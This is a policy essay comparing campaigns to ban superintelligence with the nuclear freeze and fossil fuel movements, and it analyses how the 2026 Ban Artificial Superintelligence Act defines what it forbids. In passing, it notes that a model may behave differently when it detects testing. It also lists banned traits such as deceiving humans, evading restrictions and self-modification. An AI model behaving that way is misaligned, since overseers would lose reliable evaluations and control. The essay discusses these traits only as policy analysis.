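# How campaigns to ban advanced AI differ from those against nuclear weapons and fossil fuels

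## What do the campaigns against advanced AI, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels demand?

Campaigns to ban advanced AI want governments to outlaw building AI systems above some level of capability, permanently or until developers can meet certain conditions. The usual target is superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of mental work, although legal definitions vary. Some campaigns also want to halt work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nearly all of this campaigning dates from 2023 or later. By the end of 2026 it had produced a bill in the US Congress and declared supporters in the British and Canadian parliaments, but no country had adopted a ban. Because this record is so short, campaigners and their critics both argue from older movements, most often the ones against nuclear weapons and fossil fuels.

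The precedent most in dispute in 2026 is the nuclear freeze, a 1980s proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In September, Lovely argued in *Freeze AI!* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, that people who want to stop AI should learn from the mass movement behind the freeze. Irreplaceable, a new advocacy group, also used the word in its slogan, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for walkouts at universities and in towns across the United States on October 20. On December 1, Rothman argued in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026), published in the conservative *National Review*, that the freeze was the wrong model. He recalled that the columnist Charles Krauthammer had dismissed it as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a legal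 ban on superintelligence, prefers to cite Ronald Reagan, whom the freeze movement opposed. He compares the task to Reagan's decision to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

Historians still disagree about what the nuclear freeze campaign achieved. Even if they agreed, we would not know whether a campaign against AI would have the same result, because the three movements demanded different things, and only some of the differences between warheads, oil wells and AI models affect a campaign's outcome.

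The movements all make a maximal demand, meaning they call for stopping or abolishing something outright rather than limiting or regulating it. Most policy on dangerous technology only sets limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, for example, calls on governments to prohibit particular AI behaviors and uses, such as delegating nuclear command to AI, but would let the technology keep advancing within those boundaries. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House introduced on the day Sanders announced the plan for a ban, is milder still, since its guidelines for deploying AI agents would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams. "Maximal" describes only the form of a demand, which can still be popular and leave much unchanged. The nuclear freeze was popular and would have left every existing warhead in place.

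### The nuclear freeze and the treaty of 2017

Diplomats had exchanged freeze proposals for a quarter of a century before any movement took them up. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter written while the campaign was still running, traces the idea to letters in the mid-1950s in which President Eisenhower and the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin discussed halting the production of bomb material. In 1964 the United States formally offered a partial freeze on the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have kept it behind. In 1970 the US Senate urged the president to propose a halt to further development of all strategic weapons.

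Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, turned this diplomatic idea into a public demand. Forsberg had been speaking to peace groups since 1975, according to Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, and thought they needed a common, achievable goal. Several of the main groups were already campaigning for a moratorium, but only on American weapons. In December 1979 Forsberg told a meeting of activists that if they made the moratorium bilateral, the great majority of Americans would agree with them. Earlier that year Forsberg had paired the freeze with a second aim, a "nonintervention regime," but had dropped it by the time of the speech.

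Randall Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. Its central demand was that the United States and the Soviet Union adopt a "mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons." The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft whose main purpose was to deliver such weapons. Opponents also treated the Call as the standard text. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, included it among the basic documents in its critique, *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*.

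The freeze was mutual for political and military reasons. Voters who distrusted Moscow could support it without fearing that the United States would disarm alone. Forsberg also held that the two arsenals were roughly equal and that a halt would keep them so, opening the way to deep cuts later. Opponents disputed that the arsenals were equal. A government that believes it is behind has a reason to refuse a freeze, because a freeze fixes relative positions. According to the National Academies chapter, Reagan rejected an immediate freeze because he believed the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority." The Soviet Union had made the same objection in 1964 about the United States.

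Forsberg also kept the demand simple on purpose. People could understand "stop" without knowing a missile's throw-weight. In a passage of the "Call" that Lovely quotes, Forsberg wrote that most of the public stays away from campaigns against single weapons, which involve technical and numerical arguments and one-sided measures.

The freeze that Forsberg set out in *Scientific American* in November 1982 would have ended the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, all nuclear tests, the assembly of warheads, and the testing, production and deployment of missiles built to carry them. It allowed maintenance and like-for-like replacement of existing weapons until the two sides agreed on reductions. It did not cover submarines, so each side could replace old ones with new ones as long as these carried only existing missiles. Aircraft that could drop either nuclear or conventional bombs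 were harder to classify. One option was to permit them only in a conventional role, and another was to permit new ones only as replacements. If inspectors could not check either rule, the parties would leave the aircraft out of the freeze and control the warheads.

No official version of the proposal ever settled such points, and its wording became looser as it moved into Congress. Forsberg had said that the two countries should adopt a freeze. The resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced in March 1982 called on them to "decide when and how to achieve" one. The amended text that the House of Representatives passed in May 1983 called for "pursuing the objective of negotiating" a freeze. Some supporters of earlier arms control treaties doubted that a comprehensive freeze was negotiable but endorsed it to press Reagan into talks. The National Academies chapter concludes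 that support for the freeze came to mean various things. People who cite "the freeze" in 2026 might therefore mean Forsberg's demand, a congressional resolution, or a pressure tactic whose users did not expect to get a freeze, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

The simple version of the freeze was popular with the public. In November 1980, Randy Kehler and other local activists put a freeze question on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59 percent of the vote, although Lovely reports that Reagan carried the same districts in the presidential election. Peace groups meeting in Washington in March 1981 adopted the freeze as their common strategy. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 percent of respondents in favor of a bilateral, verifiable freeze and 18 percent against. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million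 people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. That November, the freeze was on 28 state and local ballots and won on 25. Together, these referendums covered about a third of the American electorate, more than any previous vote on a single issue.

The demand to abolish nuclear weapons took legal form much later, on July 7, 2017, when 122 states at a United Nations conference voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and it entered into force in January 2021. More than seventy states have joined, but none of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons has, so the treaty binds only states that had none to give up. It goes much further than the freeze, which would have let both superpowers keep their arsenals, but the freeze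 campaign targeted the two governments that owned most of the weapons.

### No new extraction, and net zero by 2025

Climate campaigners have made maximal demands of two kinds, and AI advocates who invoke "the climate movement" seldom specify which they mean.

Some campaigns against fossil fuels aim to stop new supply. Under the slogan "keep it in the ground," they ask governments to permit no new coal mines or oil and gas fields. In 2015 Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley introduced a Keep It in the Ground Act, which would have ended new leases for fossil fuel extraction on federal land and in federal waters. The British group Just Stop Oil, which began its protests in 2022, demanded that the government end all new licenses and consents for fossil fuel projects in the United Kingdom. A parallel international campaign seeks a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, which takes its name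 and part of its structure from nuclear arms control. The treaty would end new production, then phase out existing production in a managed way. Like the nuclear freeze, which would have left deployed missiles in place, a ban on new extraction would let existing wells keep pumping, and production would decline later.

The other kind of demand sets a deadline for a result. Extinction Rebellion, which launched in Britain in October 2018, demanded that the government "reduce greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025." Net zero means that a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. In 2019, Parliament wrote the government's own target of 2050 into law. Extinction Rebellion did not name a fuel, company or machine to prohibit, and wanted a citizens' assembly to work out the means. Its demand was maximal because the date left only seven years to remake transport, heating,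 farming and industry. Meeting it would have meant changing how nearly everyone in the country lived, whereas a government can obey "issue no new licenses" by doing nothing when an application arrives.

A ban on building superintelligence resembles the first kind because it also forbids a future activity by a small number of firms. The campaigns are also directly linked through organizations. The youth climate group Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders and the Campus Climate Network were among the partners in Irreplaceable's walkout, alongside unions and consumer groups.

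### The AI demand since 2023

The call to halt AI development reached a wide public on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, but added that they did not mean a halt to AI development in general. No major laboratory paused its training as they had asked.

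Standing organizations then took up the cause. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the campaign group PauseAI says it publicly demands a pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. Another group, ControlAI, wants a ban, and its stated aim in *Superintelligent AI* is to keep superintelligence from "being created by anyone, anywhere." ControlAI says more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign.

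On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump.

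The later statement called for a longer halt than the 2023 letter but covered fewer systems. The letter asked laboratories to pause for six months, while the statement sought an open-ended prohibition that only governments could carry out. But the letter covered every model stronger than GPT-4, and such models were ordinary consumer products by 2025. The statement exempted them and applied only to a kind of system that did not yet exist.

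In 2026 American legislators turned the demand into bills. The earliest targeted AI data centers, which house the computers that train and run the models. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reported that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted a moratorium on building them until Congress passed an AI safety law. On September 3 Sanders announced a bill aimed at the technology itself. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control.

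The debate over advanced AI includes three proposals that are often called by one another's names. A pause temporarily halts the development of more capable AI. Pacing slows the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A permanent ban has no end date and no conditions for lifting it. The 2026 bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

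Pacing entered the debate through the AI industry. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that Sanders replied by continuing to call for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A headline could describe both positions as "slowing down AI," but pacing is not a maximal demand, because laboratories would keep building stronger models. Not all safety advocates want a maximal demand either. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

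Names are a poor guide to what a campaign wants. PauseAI holds that humanity should not build superintelligent systems until or unless it knows how to keep them under control. If nobody ever learns how, the pause never ends, so it is in substance the conditional prohibition of the 2025 statement. "Freeze" is an even looser term. In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable asks politicians to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" and aims for binding federal regulation by January 1, 2030, including a legal barrier against AI that endangers people and the planet. A marcher under its "Freeze AI Now" banner may want every laboratory to stop that day, but under the written program they could keep running for three more years. The meaning of the nuclear freeze loosened in the same way once it had many supporters. The practical way to tell AI campaigns' proposals apart is to ask what has to happen before work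 may resume, and who decides that it has happened.

### When does a difference between two cases matter?

A lesson from an old campaign is a causal claim that the campaigners' demand set off a series of steps that led to some effect. *Efficacy of AI Activism* offers several such lessons, for instance that the freeze campaign helped bring about the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. People who cite the freeze as a warning also make a causal claim, but about a bad effect. Either claim may be wrong about the past. If it is right, a difference between the old case and AI defeats the lesson only if it removes or reverses one of the steps. A difference that affects none of the steps does not weaken the lesson, however large it looks.

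The philosopher Mary Hesse worked out the logic of analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), using the comparison between gas molecules and billiard balls. The two share some properties, such as motion and collision, while others, such as color, belong only to the balls. Nobody yet knows whether molecules share the remaining properties, and the analogy might help predict whether they do. Hesse required that the new case not be known to lack the properties that matter causally in the familiar one. Molecules have no color, but this doesn't undermine the theory of gas pressure, because color plays no part in collisions. If molecules did not collide, the comparison would be useless for explaining pressure even if they matched billiard balls in everything else.

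Political decision-makers rarely reason so carefully. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used the Korean War, the Munich agreement of 1938 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu when they argued about Vietnam in 1965. Khong found that officials used these precedents to define the problem, judge the stakes and estimate the odds of success, not merely to sell a decision they had already made. They also tended to choose precedents by surface likeness and to keep them despite good objections. George Ball, a senior State Department official, had pointed out in 1964 that the Korean War began with an open invasion across a border and that the conflict in South Vietnam did not. This difference damaged the analogy because the United States had succeeded in Korea by driving an army back over a line, which it could not do against an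 insurgency.

*Thinking in Time* (Neustadt and May, 1986) advised officials to list how a precedent resembles and differs from their own situation before acting on it. One of its cautionary cases was the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials, with the 1918 pandemic in mind, began a program that vaccinated some 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Making the list is useful mostly because it slows people down, but it doesn't help them decide which similarities and differences matter.

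In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten features that AI shares with nuclear weapons and ten that only AI has. For example, AI is general-purpose, the private sector leads it, it has not yet caused mass deaths, and it can resemble human intelligence. They judge the differences more significant than the similarities. They show why the nuclear approach to stopping the spread of the technology to more countries would fail for AI, because a nuclear power plant can run without the processes peculiar to bomb-making, while no comparable line divides peaceful AI from harmful AI. They give no such argument for most of the other entries, and the number of entries is not evidence of how much the differences matter.

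AI's resemblance to human intelligence is perhaps the most striking item in that table, but it doesn't affect one lesson of the nuclear freeze, that a campaign can grow from a few local ballots into a national force. Activists in western Massachusetts collected signatures, voters approved a short question, and activists elsewhere copied them. None of these steps depends on whether the technology on the ballot can hold a conversation. People's fondness for their chatbots might affect how they vote, but that effect would come from the chatbots' usefulness, and people would be just as reluctant to give up an equally useful machine that didn't resemble a person.

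The demands also differ in who has to stop. Forsberg reasoned that a nuclear freeze binding both rivals would win over voters who would never accept one binding only their own side. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI in the United States by domestic law and direct the government to seek agreements abroad. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Because the bill's pause does not depend on rivals stopping too, it lacks the condition that was meant to overcome fears of one-sided disarmament, and its supporters cannot count on the majorities that backed the freeze. PauseAI's treaty and ControlAI's worldwide prohibition keep that condition, so the difference weakens the bill's version of the demand but not theirs. How much it weakens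 the bill's version is uncertain, since the evidence that mutuality won the votes is mainly Forsberg's own reasoning and a poll that asked only about a bilateral freeze.

Whether a difference matters also depends on the lesson being drawn. Critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that AI is software, which inspectors cannot count like missiles. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from the arms treaties that governments could check compliance with a ban on AI. It does not affect the lesson about local ballots, because Massachusetts voters did not have to inspect any weapons.

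*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the fullest survey of such comparisons, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI, and defends the practice. The differences that recur in this literature are that software is intangible, AI progresses quickly, private companies lead its development, monitoring is difficult, and there is no shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz argues that much of the literature does not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely alike. Some works borrow concepts, for example by adapting the theory of nuclear deterrence to rivalry over AI. Others look for what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed to lock in American dominance, and a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI could be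 rejected for the same reason. Still others use the history to show that governments once seriously considered very radical proposals, which makes it harder to dismiss radical proposals about AI out of hand.

This defense holds for those purposes. It is less help to a campaigner who says that an AI freeze will work because the freeze worked, or to a critic who says the reverse, since both are making predictions, and a prediction does need the steps to carry over. The 43 works also mostly don't address the campaigner's question. Hatz sorts them into four areas: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. All four concern what governments and experts should do, not how a public movement gets them to do it.

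Hatz also relays a warning from several of the reviewed authors that nobody can rerun nuclear history without the movement to see what would have changed. Fossil fuels provide a second case, which is most useful where it differs from the first. For instance, nearly every list of reasons why AI differs from nuclear weapons includes the leading role of private companies. States ordered and owned the warheads, and could agree with each other to stop building them. Oil and gas companies sell a product at a profit and lobby to go on selling it, much as AI companies do. The campaigns against new oil fields have therefore already dealt with private companies, while any lesson from the nuclear freeze that relies on two governments controlling their own arsenals still has to be shown to apply where private companies lead.

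## Does it matter that the thing to be banned has not been built?

Campaigners against superintelligence want governments to outlaw something that, on most definitions, nobody has built. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union already had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads between them when Randall Forsberg published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. Companies had been pumping oil from the British North Sea for almost half a century when Just Stop Oil began its protests in 2022.

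Campaigns to ban advanced AI target something that has not been built, which affects them in four ways. Campaigners have nothing to count or dismantle, no victims can testify, lawmakers have to define the AI by predicting what it will be like, and nobody owns a system that a ban would make worthless. The lack of victims and the need for prediction hurt the campaign, the lack of owners helps it, and the lack of anything to count both helps and hurts.

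A movement against something that already exists can succeed gradually. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and anti-nuclear groups can point to the treaties signed during that decline. A campaign to prevent something from being built never has this kind of progress to show its supporters. Even if it succeeds, skeptics can say that the thing would not have been built anyway. Data centers, the target of Sanders's earlier bill, suit a campaign better in this respect, because they are large buildings that neighbors can see, and a town that stops one has a concrete result to show.

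A ban on superintelligence would leave every government with none, so it would avoid the objection both superpowers made to a nuclear freeze, that it would lock in the other side's lead. But countries differ in how close they are to building superintelligence. American companies have the strongest models, so they would start nearest to it if the ban collapsed. A Chinese negotiator might therefore fear, as Soviet negotiators did, that the agreement would preserve an American advantage.

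Banning something that exists also takes property from people who will fight to keep it. Banning something unbuilt mostly avoids this, although investors may already have put money into it. When Italy banned oil and gas drilling near its coast at the end of 2015, the British company Rockhopper held rights to an offshore field it had not yet developed. An arbitration tribunal ordered Italy to pay the company about €190 million in 2022, but a review committee annulled the award in 2025. AI companies have no license to build superintelligence that a government could revoke, so their legal claim would be weaker. But their investors have bought shares at prices based on what future models might earn, which gives them a reason to lobby against a ban.

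### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system would qualify if it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity," which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

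The bill they introduced three weeks later seems to set a higher bar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a ban on systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early summary also covered systems that only match people, and it said "a broad range" where the bill says "most." Researchers usually call AI that equals people artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and keep "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses them, so the early summary would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence.

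The bill would also ban AI with what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, these are any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits.

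A third provision would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines by compute, the computing work used to train a model. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice the threshold amount of compute to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would therefore apply to a class of models that companies have been selling for years, and only the permanent ban on superintelligence is clearly aimed at something that has not been built.

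It is disputed whether the ban on precursors would cover existing models. Reason, a magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would, because the sponsors' own press release claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." That argument does not depend on the magazine's politics. Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in that way. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but even if that is true, the bill could still make the leading laboratories' main products illegal.

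The bill's definitions are less clear than its penalties require. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty." The sponsors liken the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though those can be harsher. The Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authorization. Unlike a bomb maker, who knows what he is building, a laboratory may not learn what a model can do until it has trained it. Reason notes that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a trial could depend on what the developers should have foreseen.

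### Defining a system by outcome, capability or compute

The Act defines systems in three ways that people who write about AI bans usually treat as alternatives. The clause on disempowering humanity defines a system by the outcome it might cause, the clauses on human performance and precursor traits define it by what it can do, and the pause defines it by the compute used to build it.

A lawyer who has worked for technology companies criticized the first kind in a 2025 essay, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. The lawyer argued that if a law forbids whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can apply it until the damage is done, and then nobody is left to enforce it. This is too strong, because a law could forbid AI that *could* cause extinction, just as courts punish dangerous driving when no one has crashed. But prosecutors would then have to prove what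 an untried system could do to humanity, and the defense would find experts to deny it. The Act's disempowerment clause has this weakness.

The lawyer was partly answering *what could a policy banning agi look like*, a forum post that asked whether the difficulty of defining AGI was really a dealbreaker. Laws often use vague terms, and courts work out what they mean. The lawyer replied that society will survive if a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but a single mistake about AGI could be final. Companies also have a familiar incentive to push as far as a vague law allows. Multinationals, for example, avoid tax in ways their accountants can defend, and get perhaps 80 percent of what the law meant to prevent, though that figure was an illustrative guess.

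The lawyer expected a ban to copy the European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions rely mainly on fines and do not stop a company from building a forbidden system for itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is tougher, since it would cover development and possession and could send people to prison. Criminal penalties deter better than fines but require clearer drafting, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury." Judges had been estimating the risk of an imagined typical crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. A ban that depends on whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence might face a similar challenge.

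The lawyer looked to nuclear arms control for a better model because it sets limits that inspectors can measure. The essay's examples are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and nuclear tests of any yield. These limits have less legal force than the essay suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to set inspection goals, and the missile figure comes from a voluntary arrangement on exports. Only the test ban is a treaty prohibition, and that treaty has not entered into force. The figures still show what a usable threshold looks like. The lawyer suggested that AI needs equivalents, such as the ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

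Capabilities are harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium, because the result depends on the tools, instructions and time that the tester gives the model. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Developers cannot run the full test until they have trained the model, and if it turns out to have the banned capabilities, they have already broken a ban on development. Lawmakers must therefore set a capability threshold well below the level they fear, and the lower they set it, the greater the number of harmless systems they ban.

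One advantage of limiting compute is that a laboratory can calculate it before training starts. Drafters of a treaty against superintelligence have also relied on compute limits. The lawyer feared that lawmakers would choose compute because it is easy to measure, and that companies would then find ways to build dangerous systems beneath the cap. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing open model on 1,000 worked problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model then beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. So little extra training would barely count toward a compute cap, even though it produced a large gain.

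One reply to the lawyer is that campaigners need a slogan and can leave the definition to the people who draft the law. American gun control groups asked for a ban on assault weapons, and Congress listed the forbidden models, features and magazine sizes in 1994. In the nuclear freeze movement, Forsberg left the rules for dual-purpose aircraft open and lost few supporters over it. This seems right about campaigning, but the definition can still cause problems later. The 1994 law identified many rifles by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, so manufacturers removed these and sold nearly the same guns.

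Another reply is that leaders' fear would matter more than the ban's exact wording. If the leaders of the United States and China believed that superintelligence would kill their own children, they would forbid every known way of building it and any new way that somebody found. Governments have enforced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons with sanctions and air strikes, without waiting for a court to interpret them. The lawyer's answer is that companies will tell their lawyers to find a way around whatever is written. The two sides are describing different kinds of enforcement, because determined governments can make up for loose wording when they deal with each other, while a prosecutor in an American court has to show that the text of the law covers what the company did.

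### Would the ban cover a model of late 2026?

By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, as Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

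If a single model had both abilities, the law's wording would not settle whether it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance", because the wording doesn't specify which human to compare it with. A prosecutor would choose an ordinary adult, because hardly any adult could prove a new theorem or do professional work on 41 percent of projects spread over so many trades. The defense would choose the professional who did each job, because the model failed to equal that person's work on 59 percent of the projects.

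The rest of the sentence is just as open to dispute. The parties could disagree about whether mathematics, programming and some freelance work make up "a broad range of domains," and about what counts as an easy modification. In Anthropic's comparison, its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent, so a successor roughly doubled the score. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

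Researchers have tried to make the comparison with humans testable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes a definition of AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult." The researchers adapted psychological tests for people to cover ten domains of thinking and give a score from 0 to 100 percent. The definition specifies the human and the domains, but a legislature would still have to choose the score at which a ban applies. The models' results were "jagged," much higher in some domains than in others. If a ban covered only models that reached an adult's level in all ten domains, a company could keep a very powerful model legal by leaving one weakness unfixed. If it covered any model with a high average, a model could be banned because of its high scores in domains that worry nobody.

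The answer is clearer under other definitions. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks," and a model that fails most of the freelance projects is nowhere near that. The introduced bill, as Stan describes it, probably excludes the model too, although the precursor clause might cover it. The early September wording could be read as including or excluding it. "Nobody has built it yet" is therefore true under one definition and arguable under another, and campaigners who use the claim need to say which definition they mean.

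Campaigners also have to choose between sparing existing products and leaving a margin of safety. Under a strict definition, almost no one loses a product or an investment already made, but the law applies only once a system is close to being dangerous. A looser definition would apply earlier, but it would also ban tools that people already use. AI is also improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months, so a campaign as long as the one for the nuclear freeze could begin by opposing something hypothetical and end by opposing something on sale.

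### Missiles and oil fields that did not exist yet

The older movements also tried to stop things that did not exist yet. Forsberg's proposed nuclear freeze would have stopped the next generation of missiles, including the MX, which first flew in June 1983, a month after the House passed its freeze resolution. Campaigns against new oil fields target wells that nobody has drilled. Extinction Rebellion's 2025 deadline concerned only future emissions.

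But each of these future things closely resembled a present one. The MX was a larger and more accurate version of missiles already in their silos, and the next ton of carbon dioxide will warm the planet much as the last one did, so voters could judge the new thing by the old. Opponents of superintelligence have no existing example of the same kind to point to, so they lack a means of persuasion that both earlier campaigns had. They ask voters to infer that superintelligence would be catastrophic, when the AI those voters know is a product that many of them use at work.

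The MX also had a budget and a planned site. The Air Force wanted to shuttle the missiles among thousands of shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, and ranchers there fought the plan. In 1981 the Mormon Church came out against it, and Reagan dropped the plan that October. An unbuilt weapon could provoke people who had never joined a peace march, because they knew where it would go. Superintelligence has no planned site, and the closest equivalent is a data center.

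### Bans that came before the weapon

Governments have several times banned weapons before anyone had deployed them, or when deployment had barely begun. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to put nuclear weapons in orbit or station them on the Moon. Each superpower feared that the other would put weapons in orbit, and neither had much reason to do so itself, since a missile launched from the ground is cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than an orbiting bomb. The treaty does not ban ground-based missiles, even though they pass through space. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could send a warhead through part of an orbit, and American officials accepted that this did not break the treaty.

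The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside a coastal zone twelve miles wide. Submarines already hid missiles underwater and could move them, so the parties had little use for fixed launchers on the seabed. The Soviet Union had first proposed banning all military uses of the seabed, but the United States refused because it had laid listening devices there to track Soviet submarines. The final text allowed these devices.

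The environmental modification convention, which opened for signature in 1977, bans waging war by changing the weather or other natural processes. This ban was less purely pre-emptive, since American aircraft had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to try to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. It was never clear how much rain they had added. The program embarrassed the US government when it became public, and the government gave up little by renouncing an unreliable weapon. The treaty bans only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects," so smaller efforts remain legal.

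The ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted as a protocol in 1995, came closest to making someone give something up. A Chinese company was already marketing a portable model, and the US Army was developing another, which it canceled that year. The International Committee of the Red Cross had spent years gathering military and medical experts to describe what it would be like to come home from a war permanently blind. Armies had reason to fear that their enemies would use such weapons. They also kept the lasers they relied on for measuring distance and guiding bombs, because the protocol covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently.

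These treaties show that governments can ban what does not yet exist. They also show that a ban can pass before there are any victims, since people could understand the harm of a blinding laser weapon without meeting a soldier blinded by one. In each case, though, military planners expected little from the weapon or had a better way of doing the same job, and no large industry planned to sell it to the public. AI companies expect superintelligence to be immensely valuable, and governments expect it to bring military power. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," as Roll Call reported. None of the four treaties required a government to give up something its leader described in that way.

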